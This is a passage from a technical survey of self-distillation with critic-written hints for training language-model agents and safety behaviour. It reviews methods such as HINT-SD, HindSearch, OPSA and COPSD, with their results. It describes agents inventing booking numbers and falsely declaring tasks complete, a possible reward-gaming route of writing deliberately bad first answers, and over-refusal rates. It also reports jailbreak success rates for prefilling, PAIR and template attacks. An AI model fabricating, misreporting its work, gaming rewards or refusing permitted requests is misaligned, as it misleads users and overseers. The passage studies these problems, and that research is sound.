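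The ability to use hints is a stricter requirement. SDPO's weak results on very small models and its collapse on a base model suggest that a model has to follow instructions reasonably well before its hinted probabilities are worth copying. The evidence on mathematics is less settled. Li and colleagues saw SDPO collapse there, but Kara and Ersoy, and Shrestha and Tessier, improved their learners with other forms of self-distillation. CriticOPD succeeded with a teacher larger than the learner and a new ending after the last error.

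Fine-tuning on revisions still has a practical advantage: the text can be checked before training. If a hint leads to a wrong or harmful revision, a filter can discard it. SDPO produces no revision to inspect, so a bad hint directly affects the probabilities used for training. A trainer can regain some of this protection by generating a revision only to test the hint, as OPCD does, but this requires the extra generation that SDPO was designed to avoid.

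## Placing hints inside long agent runs

In most of the experiments so far, the learner wrote one answer at a time. An agent works in turns, in each of which it writes a message, usually with a call to a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls before a test checks whether the whole run succeeded, and GRPO then gives every turn the same advantage.

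This final reward contains very little information about any single turn. Suppose half of an agent's runs include a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The agent recovers each time, but the wasted turn lowers its chance of success from 51% to 49%. With four runs of each kind, chance typically moves the difference in average reward by about 35 points, while the true difference is 2. Reducing the noise to 2 points would take about 2,500 runs in total. Meanwhile, every successful run that contains the bad call makes the model more likely to repeat it.

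Placing the hint at the point of error avoids this averaging. The trainer uses the self-distillation loss from the previous section, but sums it only over the tokens of the faulty turn. Training may still change the model's behavior on other turns, because the same weights produce every turn.

### Cursor's account of Composer 2.5

A commercial developer reported using this procedure in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the training of a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Its example is the same kind of error. The model calls a tool that isn't available, gets the message "Tool not found" and goes on to make many valid calls, so the error hardly affects the final reward. Training then proceeds as follows:

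1. The trainer inserts a short hint just before the faulty message, in this case a reminder with a list of the available tools.
2. The model with the hint in its context gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.
3. For that turn only, a KL loss moves the unhinted model towards these probabilities.
4. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole run.

Cursor says it used the method for many behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates with users. Cursor's post doesn't specify what writes the hints or picks the messages that need them. If the model calls a missing tool, a fixed template would be enough to write the hint, since the error message identifies the turn and the list of tools is known. A confusing explanation produces no error message, so a person or a critic model would have to find it.

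Cursor is describing its own model, and its post doesn't isolate the method's effect because the benchmark results are for the finished model, which also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor adds that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well. The post is good evidence that a company found the method practical at scale, but not that the hints improved the model.

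### Reading the next message or the whole run

The easiest place to look for an error is the message that follows the action. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026), a critic reads each of the agent's messages together with the user's reply or the tool's output. The critic votes on whether the action was good, bad or unclear. It also decides whether the reply or output contains useful hindsight and, if so, writes a hint of one to three sentences. "You should have checked the file first" would produce a vote and a hint, while "thanks" would produce only a vote. The training loss adds a GRPO term based on the votes to a self-distillation term based on the hints.

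The main test used three simulated users who gave the agent homework tasks. A student disliked answers that looked AI-written, for example because they used bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. Training one Qwen3-4B model for all three users took about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for GRPO on the votes alone, 29.7 for the hints alone, and 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store preferences in memory. With a separate model for each user, the advantage over the memory systems disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1).

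The benefit depended on which hint the trainer chose. The critic writes three candidates, and the trainer keeps the one that makes the hinted model's likely tokens overlap most with the learner's. With Qwen3-32B as the learner, choosing hints this way took 12.5 sessions, while choosing at random took 16.1, slightly worse than GRPO without hints (15.8). The rule favours hints that ask for small changes, so it may discard a correct hint that calls for something the learner would rarely write.

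These preferences are easy to recognise in the next message. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on longer tasks. Adding a reward for each turn to the final reward raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 with tool calls and from 0.31 to 0.33 with graphical interfaces. Those figures measure the effect of the votes, not the hints. The hints had an advantage over both kinds of reward in training curves on mathematics with tool calls.

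The message after a turn can mislead the critic when a failure surfaces late. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a flight. At turn 4 the agent notices that the flight costs $300, not the $850 the user expected, and asks for confirmation without booking. The user's next message treats the trip as booked and asks for insurance. At turn 5 the agent makes up a booking number and gets the error "Booking not found", and at turn 7 it fails again with the same number. OpenClaw-RL's instructions tell the critic to treat the user moving on as a sign of success, so it would probably approve turn 4 and see the first problem at turn 5.

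In HINT-SD, the critic reads the whole failed run and identifies up to three faulty turns, with a separate hint for each. In this example, its hints were to make the booking at turn 4 and not to use an invented number at turn 5. The second hint encourages honesty. The first is more doubtful, because users often want an agent to ask before spending money at an unexpected price. The critic's only feedback on the run was that the task had failed, and a hint based on that can train away reasonable caution.

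By default, the critic is a slowly moving average of the learner. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on BFCL v3, which tests function calls over several turns, and on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts per task.

| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.94% | 5.98% |
| GRPO | 31.56% | 7.49% |
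| SDPO, with one hint for the whole run | 30.78% | 9.74% |
| OpenClaw-RL | 28.28% | 7.65% |
| HINT-SD, first faulty turn only | 36.25% | 16.54% |
| HINT-SD, up to three turns | 41.88% | 18.46% |
| The same, with GPT-5.4-mini as critic | 48.59% | 20.81% |

The comparison with SDPO is the most informative because both methods use hints written after reading the whole run. SDPO puts the hint at the start and trains on every action. But after the faulty turn, the learner's run differs from the one the hinted model would have produced, so the hinted probabilities for later turns are poor targets. Yeo and colleagues support this explanation with a separate test without training, in which they put the same hint either at the start of a new run or just before the faulty action in a replay of the old one. The hint raised success on BFCL by 2.68 points at the start and by 8.67 points just before the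 faulty action. On AppWorld, the gains were only 0.44 and 2.16 points.

HINT-SD's advantage over OpenClaw-RL is limited evidence about which way of finding errors is better, because Yeo and colleagues adapted OpenClaw-RL to their own tasks and the two methods also differ in their rewards and losses. A training step took 37 seconds with HINT-SD and 85 with OpenClaw-RL, because HINT-SD's critic doesn't have to comment on every turn.

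### One hint for every search

*HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) came to the opposite conclusion about targeting a single turn. The learner, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. After a failed run, a frozen Qwen3.6-27B reads the run and the correct answer and writes one or two sentences on what the agent should have done. This hint is placed before every search in the run. Self-distillation applies only to the words of the search queries, and GRPO trains the rest.

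Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged over seven question sets.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, the best earlier method | 33.6% |
| HindSearch | 39.4% |
| Critic doesn't see the correct answer | 34.7% |
| Hint only at the earliest critical search | 35.5% |
| Loss taken from OpenClaw-RL | 32.7% |

A second run of the full method reached 39.2%, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Most of the gain depends on giving the critic the correct answer. The critic's strength also matters. Replacing the critic with Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy to 34.8%, while using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another family, gave 39.6%.

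Targeting one search lowered performance by 3.9 points, whereas targeting helped in HINT-SD. The length of the runs may explain the difference. In runs of at most four turns, a criticism such as "the agent should have split the question differently" applies to nearly every search, and Liu, Wang and colleagues found that it fits poorly when attached to just one. HindSearch is still selective in that it never applies the hint to the final answer. In a run with hundreds of calls, most turns are unrelated to a given error, so putting the hint before every turn would mostly add noise.

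HindSearch's loss also works differently from ordinary self-distillation. For each token in a query, the update is

w · ∇log π(token | h), where h is everything in the run before the token and w is the token signal limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A negative signal gives w = 0, so the hint can make a good part of a query more likely but can't directly make a bad part less likely. The hint also acts only on words the learner wrote, so a hint that recommends adding "1985" to a query has no direct effect on "1985" until some failed run contains it.

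### Blaming the wrong turn

All these methods except HindSearch's depend on finding the right turn, which models do only moderately well. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), models that read a failed run step by step named the faulty step in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the setting. Models that read the whole log at once named it in 4% to 14%. Newer models do better. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 text-game runs of 30 steps, each with one planted error, and all three found the error 56% to 59% of the time. On a small set of naturally occurring agent failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 54.5%.

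A critic can score well at locating errors without learning to recognise them. In the text-game runs, the log contained no reasoning after the planted error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the labels, and both scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers filled the gap with ordinary reasoning, the same models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless in a real run. Anyone training a specialised critic to locate errors should run a similar check before using its hints.

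HINT-SD's own figures look better but should be read with similar caution. GPT-5.4-mini judged 90.7% of the selected turns relevant to the failure. For errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation, the selected turn was within one turn of GPT-5.4-mini's own choice 85.1% of the time, but matched it exactly only 57.4% of the time. The exact-match rate matters more because the loss applies only to the selected turn. GPT-5.4-mini could also make the same mistakes as the model that selected the turns.

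Critics tend to attribute an error to the place where it becomes visible. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then used it in a search. The tool returned "user not found". When the hinted model was given only this reply, its predictions differed from the learner's mainly on the customer's name. When it was also given a diagnosis based on the whole run, they differed on the choice of tool. Across all turns where the learner chose the wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the divergence between the two models with the reply alone and 37.6% with the diagnosis added. This matters for honesty because a learner corrected only on the customer's name might just invent a different one.

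Reading the whole run doesn't remove the problem. One of the researchers labelled 75 of the diagnoses the learner wrote about its own runs. About 59% were correct, 9% partly correct, 17% incorrect and 15% too empty to use. A recurring fault was blaming the latest turn instead of an earlier decision. Training still worked, probably because the diagnosis only changes the hinted probabilities and is never a training target. When the learner instead imitated the corrected actions that came with the diagnoses, its success rate was 5.8 points lower.

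*DeFA* (2026) uses a stricter test to decide which step caused a failure. A model considers whether a correct alternative was possible at the suspected step and whether taking it would have led to success. In a simulated training environment, one could test this directly by replaying the run up to that step, inserting the hint and checking whether the agent succeeds more often. This would require extra runs, and it can't be done where actions have lasting effects.

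### Hindsight the agent could not have used

A critic that has read the end of a run, or the correct answer, has information that the agent didn't have at the time. In one HindSearch example, the agent had to find who directed the 1985 film *Brazil*. It searched for "director of Brazil", got pages about the country and answered Glauber Rocha. The critic rightly wrote that the query should have specified the film, but one of the two queries it suggested was "Terry Gilliam Brazil 1985", which the agent could only have written if it already had the answer.

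Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that such leaks did little harm, because accuracy rose by about 5.8 points both on the question sets used in training and on the others. Their loss also limits the damage because, unlike a loss that compares all possible tokens, it can't directly teach a name that the learner never put in a query.

The same study of diagnoses shows how harmful too much hindsight can be. The learner in the table is Qwen3-4B, and the three self-distillation rows differ only in the hinted model's context.

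| What the hinted model reads | Customer service | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None (learner before training) | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| A successful run by another model | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| The tool's reply to that turn | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Reply, final outcome and diagnosis of that turn | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| None (GRPO) | 33.2% | 65.0% |

Using a complete successful run as the hint made the learner worse than no training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that the hinted model rewards actions for matching the successful run, even if they make no sense in the current one. The diagnosis also draws on later events, but it includes only what was wrong with the current decision.

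*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this damage. With an instruction that named the right data source, the agent solved an AppWorld task in two turns by fetching a user's music recommendations and submitting the most frequent artist. After self-distillation, the agent also took two turns without the instruction, but it fetched playlists instead, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that had no value.

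Suppose two data sources are equally likely to be the right one, and nothing the agent has seen tells it which. The hinted model picks the right one with probability 1. If the loss is the KL divergence of the hinted distribution from the learner's, the learner's best option is to give each source a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, however long it trains. The confident closing message is the same whichever source is right, so the learner can copy it perfectly. The learner should look up which source to use, but training makes this less likely because the hinted model doesn't need to look it up. If an agent with access to real accounts reports unfinished work as complete, that is a failure of honesty as well as skill.

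Su and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the instruction in the prompt and out of the loss. If most runs on a task fail, the agent tries again with the instruction, and GRPO trains on those runs with the instruction still in view. The average score was 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with plain GRPO. Song and colleagues found that leaving a critique in the context often did little to improve first answers. Leaving the instruction in the context may work better here because it usually determines only one turn of a successful run, so the reward also reinforces many turns that the agent could have produced without it.

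HINT-SD improved its learner on the same benchmark with self-distillation, so the method doesn't always fail there. *One Symptom, Three Levers* proposes a rule that fits these results. Extra information is safe if the learner could work it out from what it will see at test time. In one HINT-SD run, the hint was to use the login result the agent had received a few turns earlier, which meets this condition. Cursor's list of tools also meets it if the agent's normal instructions contain the list, but the name Terry Gilliam does not.

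A trainer can apply part of the rule when writing hints. For tasks with tool calls, OpenClaw-RL instructs its critic to leave out any number, value or piece of code that appears only in the next message. If the critic can't write a useful hint under these limits, it must write none. A program could enforce the same rule by checking that every name and number in the hint appears in the earlier turns, but it would miss a hint that reveals later events in general terms, such as advice to avoid a website that turns out to be down.

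## Using hints to teach safety and principles

In mathematics, an answer key shows whether a hint worked, but there is no answer key for a question like "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The critic has to apply a rule or a value instead. The learner may refuse this harmless question because it involves toxic fumes, which is called over-refusal, or it may answer and then explain how to produce more fumes. A hint that corrects one of these errors can easily cause the other, so a trainer has to measure both.

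### Critiques against a written principle

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early version of the procedure. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer against a principle picked at random from a short list, and rewrote the answer. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the revisions, without the critiques. In a second stage, a language model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

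The same model was both learner and critic. To test whether the critiques were needed, the paper also asked for revisions without them. Critiques made smaller models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions still improved. If a model has already learned what a harmless answer looks like, asking for one may be enough.

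Mistake analysis, a method from 2023, trains on the explanation instead of the revision. The model reads a question, a harmful answer and a reminder that the answer is harmful, then explains why it is harmful. It then learns to write the same explanation without the reminder. The loss has the same form as in feedback modelling, so training teaches the model to recognise harm, which may or may not make it better at avoiding it.

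### Fixed instructions and critic-written hints

Most of the 2026 work on safety uses self-distillation, but the hinted model reads a fixed instruction instead of a critique of the learner's answer. The instruction is the same for every answer to a class of questions. Suppose the learner refuses to answer the question about cleaning products. An instruction to decline anything that could help someone cause harm makes the words "I can't help" more likely, so training reinforces the mistake. A critic that has read the refusal could write that the user wants to avoid the fumes and that the answer should name the dangerous combinations. The token signal at "I can't help" would then be negative.

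Fixed instructions take much less compute because they don't require running a critic. They may also be enough when the same correction applies to thousands of answers, for example if the learner complies with requests it should refuse.

### OPSA and the choice of instruction

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method called OPSA. The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. In OPSA, the hinted model is a frozen copy of the learner. It reads one instruction when the prompt is harmful and another, which encourages a helpful answer, when the prompt is harmless. The trainer therefore needs a label for every prompt, and that label indicates whether the correct decision is to refuse or answer.

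To choose the instruction for harmful prompts, Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and measured each one's teacher flip rate:

flip rate = share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer without the instruction and a safe one with it.

Measuring the flip rate needs no training. Across three models and three instructions, flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%, and a higher rate always went with less harmful behaviour after training. The pattern is plausible, but with only three instructions, any one model would show it by chance one time in six.

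The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe answers the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse. Each cell below gives percentages before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. R1-Distill models are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9, 19.0, 15.4 | 1.7, 14.8, 6.4 | 51.7, 44.3, 48.0 |
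| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2, 13.8, 3.9 | 0.2, 4.6, 11.9 | 71.4, 67.8, 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3, 1.1, 1.9 | 0.8, 8.1, 6.2 | 84.0, 83.3, 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3, 42.0, 32.3 | 0.7, 13.9, 6.3 | 61.2, 57.6, 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8, 10.0, 8.8 | 0.3, 8.0, 4.1 | 73.0, 71.1, 71.8 |

OPSA usually beats ThinkSafe on all three measures, which fits the earlier finding that matching probabilities works better than fine-tuning on text. But every model refuses more harmless requests than it did before training. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the harmless prompts in one test set before training and 20.8% of them afterwards. OPSA still scores above ThinkSafe on this model for overall safety because the paper averages three harm tests and two refusal tests. Qwen3-8B's apparent improvement in reasoning comes entirely from code, as its mathematics and science scores fell slightly. Fine-tuning on another model's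 safe answers raised one of the two code scores by almost as much, so OPSA probably didn't make the model a better reasoner.

The instruction mainly affects the start of an answer. On harmful prompts, the hinted and unhinted models differed most over the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded by about the thirtieth. OPSA accordingly did best against prefilling, an attack that writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. This attack succeeded at most 3.6% of the time on any of the five models, compared with up to 14.3% after ThinkSafe. Against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt after failures, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five. For Qwen3-8B, human-written jailbreak templates worked 0.7% of the time on average, but 61.6% of the harmful requests succeeded with at least one template.

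### Why a safety constitution shortens the answers

A model can become much less useful without refusing. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) gave the hinted model a safety constitution, a set of written rules for judging risk and responding to it. The learner was Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text. After self-distillation, judge models preferred its answers to the original model's 64.5% of the time for safety, but only 25.0% for helpfulness.

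In one example, a user asked about training circus elephants. The original model described the methods and explained why many experts consider them abusive. The trained model opened by declining to help, summarised the objections in a few sentences and offered to suggest resources on elephant welfare.

Wen and colleagues first checked whether the learner was copying phrases from the constitution, and found very little overlap in wording. The problem came from the hinted model, whose answers became shorter, less varied and more like refusals when the constitution was in its context. Reverse KL made this worse because it heavily penalises the learner for any word to which the hinted model assigns a very low probability.

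They also offer a geometric account. It treats an answer as a point with two coordinates, one for expressiveness and one for risk, whose directions are related by a number ρ between −1 and 1. If the constitution only pushes against risk above a limit, then

change in expressiveness ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ²) × (strength of the push) × (risk above the limit).

Expressiveness falls by about two thirds of the push against risk when ρ = −0.5 and doesn't change when ρ = 0. The formula shows how a rule that doesn't refer to length could shorten answers, but only if ρ is negative, which the derivation assumes. The formula is therefore more useful as a description of the collapse than as evidence for its cause.

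The remedy, COPSD, is to fine-tune the teacher before it teaches anything. Its training examples all have the constitution in the prompt, and they come from two sources:

- ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, so that the teacher learns to read the rules without becoming terse;
- safety-related requests with answers that frontier models wrote under the constitution. The original model rewrites these in its own style, and the researchers select them to match its usual answer lengths.

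The learner then trains to match this teacher's probabilities. In the table, the first two columns show how often judges preferred the answer over the original model's. VLGuard is a separate test with harmful and harmless requests.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Preferred for safety | Preferred for helpfulness | VLGuard, safe on harmful requests | VLGuard, answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
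| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 95.1% | 51.8% |
| Self-distillation with the constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned teacher without it | 62.1% | 62.7% | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| COPSD | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 94.8% |

Over-refusal tests aren't enough to detect a loss of helpfulness. In the last column, plain self-distillation looks slightly better than no training, although it made the answers much less helpful. OPSA's published comparisons could miss the same problem because they rely on harm rates, refusal rates and reasoning scores.

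COPSD restored helpfulness but was somewhat less safe on VLGuard than plain self-distillation. It largely preserved reasoning. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 74.8% to 72.7%, while GRPO lowered it to 57.3%. The teacher needs careful preparation. Fine-tuning it for five passes over the data instead of two cut the learner's safety preference from 77.8% to 55.7%, and leaving out the original model's own answers lowered MathVista accuracy to 64.6%. Some of the teacher's examples come from frontier models, so the result isn't purely self-distillation. On InternVL-3.5-8B, distillation from a teacher without the constitution did nearly as well as COPSD, so the benefit of having the rules in the context varies between models.

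### Training on only a few tokens

Liu, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) argue in *EOPSA* that most of the changes a safety instruction causes are unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the hinted model and the learner. Most of these tokens were function words, changes of vocabulary, or places where both models preferred the same word with different confidence.

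The recoverability problem in mathematics also appeared in safety training. The longer the learner's unsafe answer was, the less often the hinted model could steer it back to a safe ending. EOPSA therefore begins with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones only once the hinted model can steer at least 75% of them back to safety. It applies the loss only where the difference between the two models' preferred words is on a list of safety-related changes, such as from "The" to "Wait" or from "make" to "check". A judge model compiles the list for each model family before training.

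Each cell gives percentages before training, after OPSA, and after EOPSA. The tests differ from those in the OPSA paper, so the figures can't be compared across the two tables.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6, 11.3, 8.9 | 0.2, 10.6, 6.2 | 62.8, 59.9, 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6, 3.3, 1.9 | 1.2, 6.4, 6.2 | 74.7, 73.6, 74.3 |
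| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8, 6.6, 3.9 | 1.4, 12.6, 14.6 | 66.7, 65.7, 66.7 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on about seven tokens per answer, compared with almost 800 for OPSA. The two methods used different amounts of data, so plain self-distillation on the same data as EOPSA is a better baseline. Against that baseline, harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 8.9%, and most of the gain came from selecting tokens rather than limiting length.

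The tokens that Liu and colleagues discard also affect safety. Training only on function words and punctuation lowered harmful answers from 45.6% to 24.4%. Training on the safety-related words had a larger effect with fewer updates, and it damaged coding ability less. The bigger limitation is that a word list can't identify a misleading claim about a medicine. It can identify where a model starts to reconsider or refuse, but a misleading claim contains no characteristic word, so the critic has to read the answer to find it.

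### Hints that depend on the model's errors

Some methods are closer to using a critic because the learner's mistakes affect which hint it gets. In *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons about a request with a set of safety rules in view. To make this harder, the researchers start its reasoning with a passage from an earlier, unguided attempt. This passage often leads towards a harmful answer. If the model then fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint. A moderation model filters the results, and the researchers fine-tune the original model to produce the successful reasoning without the rules or the hint. The fine-tuned model generates the data for the next round.

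The model receives a hint only after a failure, and the hint always uses the same words to state that the request is harmful, that the model must refuse, and that its reasoning may contain errors. In the terms used earlier for mathematics, this hint leaks the answer and is vague about the mistake. When the model instead wrongly refuses a harmless request, the filter discards the attempt, and the model receives no hint to help correct it.

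After two rounds, the share of safe responses to jailbreak attacks rose from 21.9% to 93.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 20.8% to 95.8% for Qwen3-14B. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning written under the rules reached 81.1% and 87.4%. Safety was consistently lower without the hint, so even this generic text was useful. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly for the DeepSeek model, from 12.9% to 11.6%, but rose from 6.0% to 14.1% for Qwen3-14B. General abilities hardly changed. Removing a second set of rules, calling for informative and helpful answers, raised over-refusal by four to five points in both models but barely changed safety, which suggests that having rules only against harm makes a model needlessly cautious.

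SGASA uses both kinds of error. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, have a model write its own guideline from a few labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The model applies the guideline to new prompts and receives up to eight harmful ones that it failed to refuse and eight harmless ones that it wrongly refused. It then rewrites the whole guideline. After four revisions, it keeps the version with the highest

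score = (refusal rate on harmful prompts + answer rate on harmless prompts) / 2.

With its guideline in the prompt, Qwen3-8B answered 93.3% of harmful requests disguised as educational ones safely, up from 6.7%, and it didn't refuse any of the harmless requests. A guideline that makes the model refuse everything scores only 50%.

The quality of the guideline mattered a good deal. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, Qwen3-4B's overall score rose from 70.7% to 77.6% with its own guideline, to 82.6% with a short standard safety prompt, and to 92.8% with a guideline written by Qwen3-8B. The 4B model's guideline told it to answer requests that were clearly fictional, so someone could get around it by presenting a harmful request as a story. The 8B model's guideline also worked better than the 14B model's across the models tested, so a larger critic doesn't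 always write a better guideline.

Wang and colleagues then trained the 8B and 14B models to behave this way without the guideline in the prompt. On WildJailbreak, the fine-tuned models gained 14.1 and 13.3 points, roughly three fifths to two thirds of what they had gained with the guideline in the prompt. They also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. SGASA revises its guideline in response to groups of errors rather than a single answer, but the guideline is the clearest example here of text that changes when the learner is too cautious.

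### Learning to criticise answers against new principles

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again uses critiques of individual answers, this time to train a model to follow principles it did not see in training, such as a bank's rules for financial advice. As in Double-Checker, the model keeps writing critiques after training. It drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles in its prompt and revises it if necessary.

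In the first phase, the learner answers a question given 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125 that people had proposed. GPT-4.1, acting as the critic, then identifies principles the answer could follow better, decides whether to keep or revise the answer, and writes any revision. Bell and colleagues fine-tune the learner on the whole sequence. They made sure that a third of the examples keep the first answer, so the learner also sees cases where no change is needed.

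The second phase uses GRPO. A judge rewards the learner if the revision beats its first answer, and also if the first answer beats one from the model before training. Without the second comparison, the learner could earn easy rewards by writing a bad first answer and then fixing it.

Claude Opus 4.8 judged how well the models' answers followed new principles, and preferred the trained models to the originals with the same principles in the prompt 82.5% to 94.7% of the time, across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It preferred them to the original models prompted to criticise and revise their answers 66.8% to 86.9% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from revising more often, as the trained models revised over 90% of their answers. When both versions revised, the two Olmo models' advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude still preferred the trained version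 of Tulu-3-8B 82.9% of the time, so training made that model's revisions better as well as more frequent.

Bell and colleagues also reproduced Constitutional AI on Olmo-3-7B, and the judge preferred Reflect-Reasoning over the resulting model 77.1% of the time. Constitutional AI trains for a fixed set of principles and this test used new ones, so the result doesn't show that it is worse at its own task. The trained models refused about as often as the originals, but the share of refusals that gave no explanation or alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5%.

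A model that learns to follow whatever principles it receives might also follow bad ones. To test this, the researchers put a constitution of harmful principles in the prompt. Both the original and the trained model complied with harmful requests in at most 0.4% of cases. The researchers reported compliance rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Prompt | Original model | After Reflect-Reasoning |
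|---|---|---|
| No principles | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Safety principles | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful principles | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Training didn't make the model easier to misuse in this way. But the test was mild, since the harmful principles made both models safer than no principles did, perhaps because the models recognised them as an attack. A harder test would use principles that sound reasonable but lead to harm, such as a lender's instruction to stay positive about every loan. The results for bias were similar. A constitution that encouraged biased answers raised the original model's bias score on ambiguous questions to 0.302, but the trained model's score was −0.006, or almost no bias. So the trained model follows new principles only within limits set by its earlier training. This is reassuring when the new principles are bad, but it also means a deployer can't assume that every instruction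 will take effect.

### What a direct comparison would need

These results show that text in the hinted model's context can change safety behaviour and that much of the change remains without that text. They give little evidence on whether a critique of the particular answer works better than a fixed instruction. OPSA, COPSD and EOPSA don't use such critiques. Reflect-Reasoning and OPCD do, but Reflect-Reasoning doesn't train a matching model on fixed instructions alone, and OPCD's alignment result concerned only checkable instructions.

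A useful experiment would train one learner on the same prompts with the same self-distillation loss, changing only what the hinted model reads:

- a label stating whether the request is harmful;
- the fixed safety instruction;
- the instruction and a critique of this answer;
- the instruction and a critique of an answer to another request.

The label would show how much of the gain comes from telling the model which requests to refuse. The mismatched critique would be a placebo. The researchers would have to compare harm, over-refusal and, because of COPSD's finding, the quality of the answers that the learner does give. They should also include wrong critiques, since a critic that flags everything as dangerous would teach over-refusal more efficiently than a fixed rule.

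When a model should clearly refuse or clearly comply, the fixed instruction would probably work about as well as a critic's hints, because the correction is nearly the same each time and falls on the first few words. A critic is more useful when only part of an answer is wrong, as when the reply about cleaning products gives good advice but includes a detail it should have left out. A critic should also be more useful for teaching honesty, where the fault may be a single overconfident sentence. None of the six papers tests whether training removes misleading claims, so this advantage remains a prediction.

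### Whose values enter the training data

Two competent critics may disagree about whether an answer is respectful or suitable for a child, even though they should agree about whether 91 is prime. The learner will pick up the view of whichever critic the trainer chose. STAR-S takes its safety rules from OpenAI's policies, so a model from another developer learns OpenAI's standards. STAR-S also keeps only the refusals and answers that a moderation model accepts, so the data reflects that model's judgement too. COPSD gets examples of acceptable behaviour from frontier models.

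Collecting principles from the public doesn't solve this by itself. The pool in Reflect-Reasoning includes a principle about presenting information in an age-appropriate way, but GPT-4.1 decides what that means for a given question about sex or religion. When Bell and colleagues asked 162 people to compare answers against stated principles, individuals agreed with the majority of the others only 52% to 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the majority 73% to 79% of the time, so it followed the common view at least as well as a typical person did. However, the annotators and the company behind the judge were all based in the United States, so this agreement doesn't show that people elsewhere would accept the same reading of a principle.

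A written critique identifies the principle an answer broke and explains why, so people can see how the critic interpreted that principle. A fixed instruction affects thousands of probabilities but leaves no record of how the hinted model interpreted it in any one case. A trainer could show a sample of critiques to people from the countries where the model will be used and drop the kinds they reject before training begins. This would cost far less than having them write the critiques, but it wouldn't reveal problems that the critiques leave out.

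## When the critic is wrong

A mistaken critique can have no effect, or it can make the learner worse. The table sorts critics' mistakes, using the coat problem as an example. The correct price is $66, and the learner's usual mistake, 80 − 25 = 55, leads to $60.50.

| Critic's error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | The critic approves $60.50. | The mistake stays, and the answer may enter the training data as a good one. |
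| False alarm | The learner answers $66, and the critic objects that 25 means $25. | The learner may change its answer to $60.50. |
| Right place, wrong reason | The critic objects to 80 − 25 because the tax should come first. | The learner computes 88 − 25 and gets $63. |
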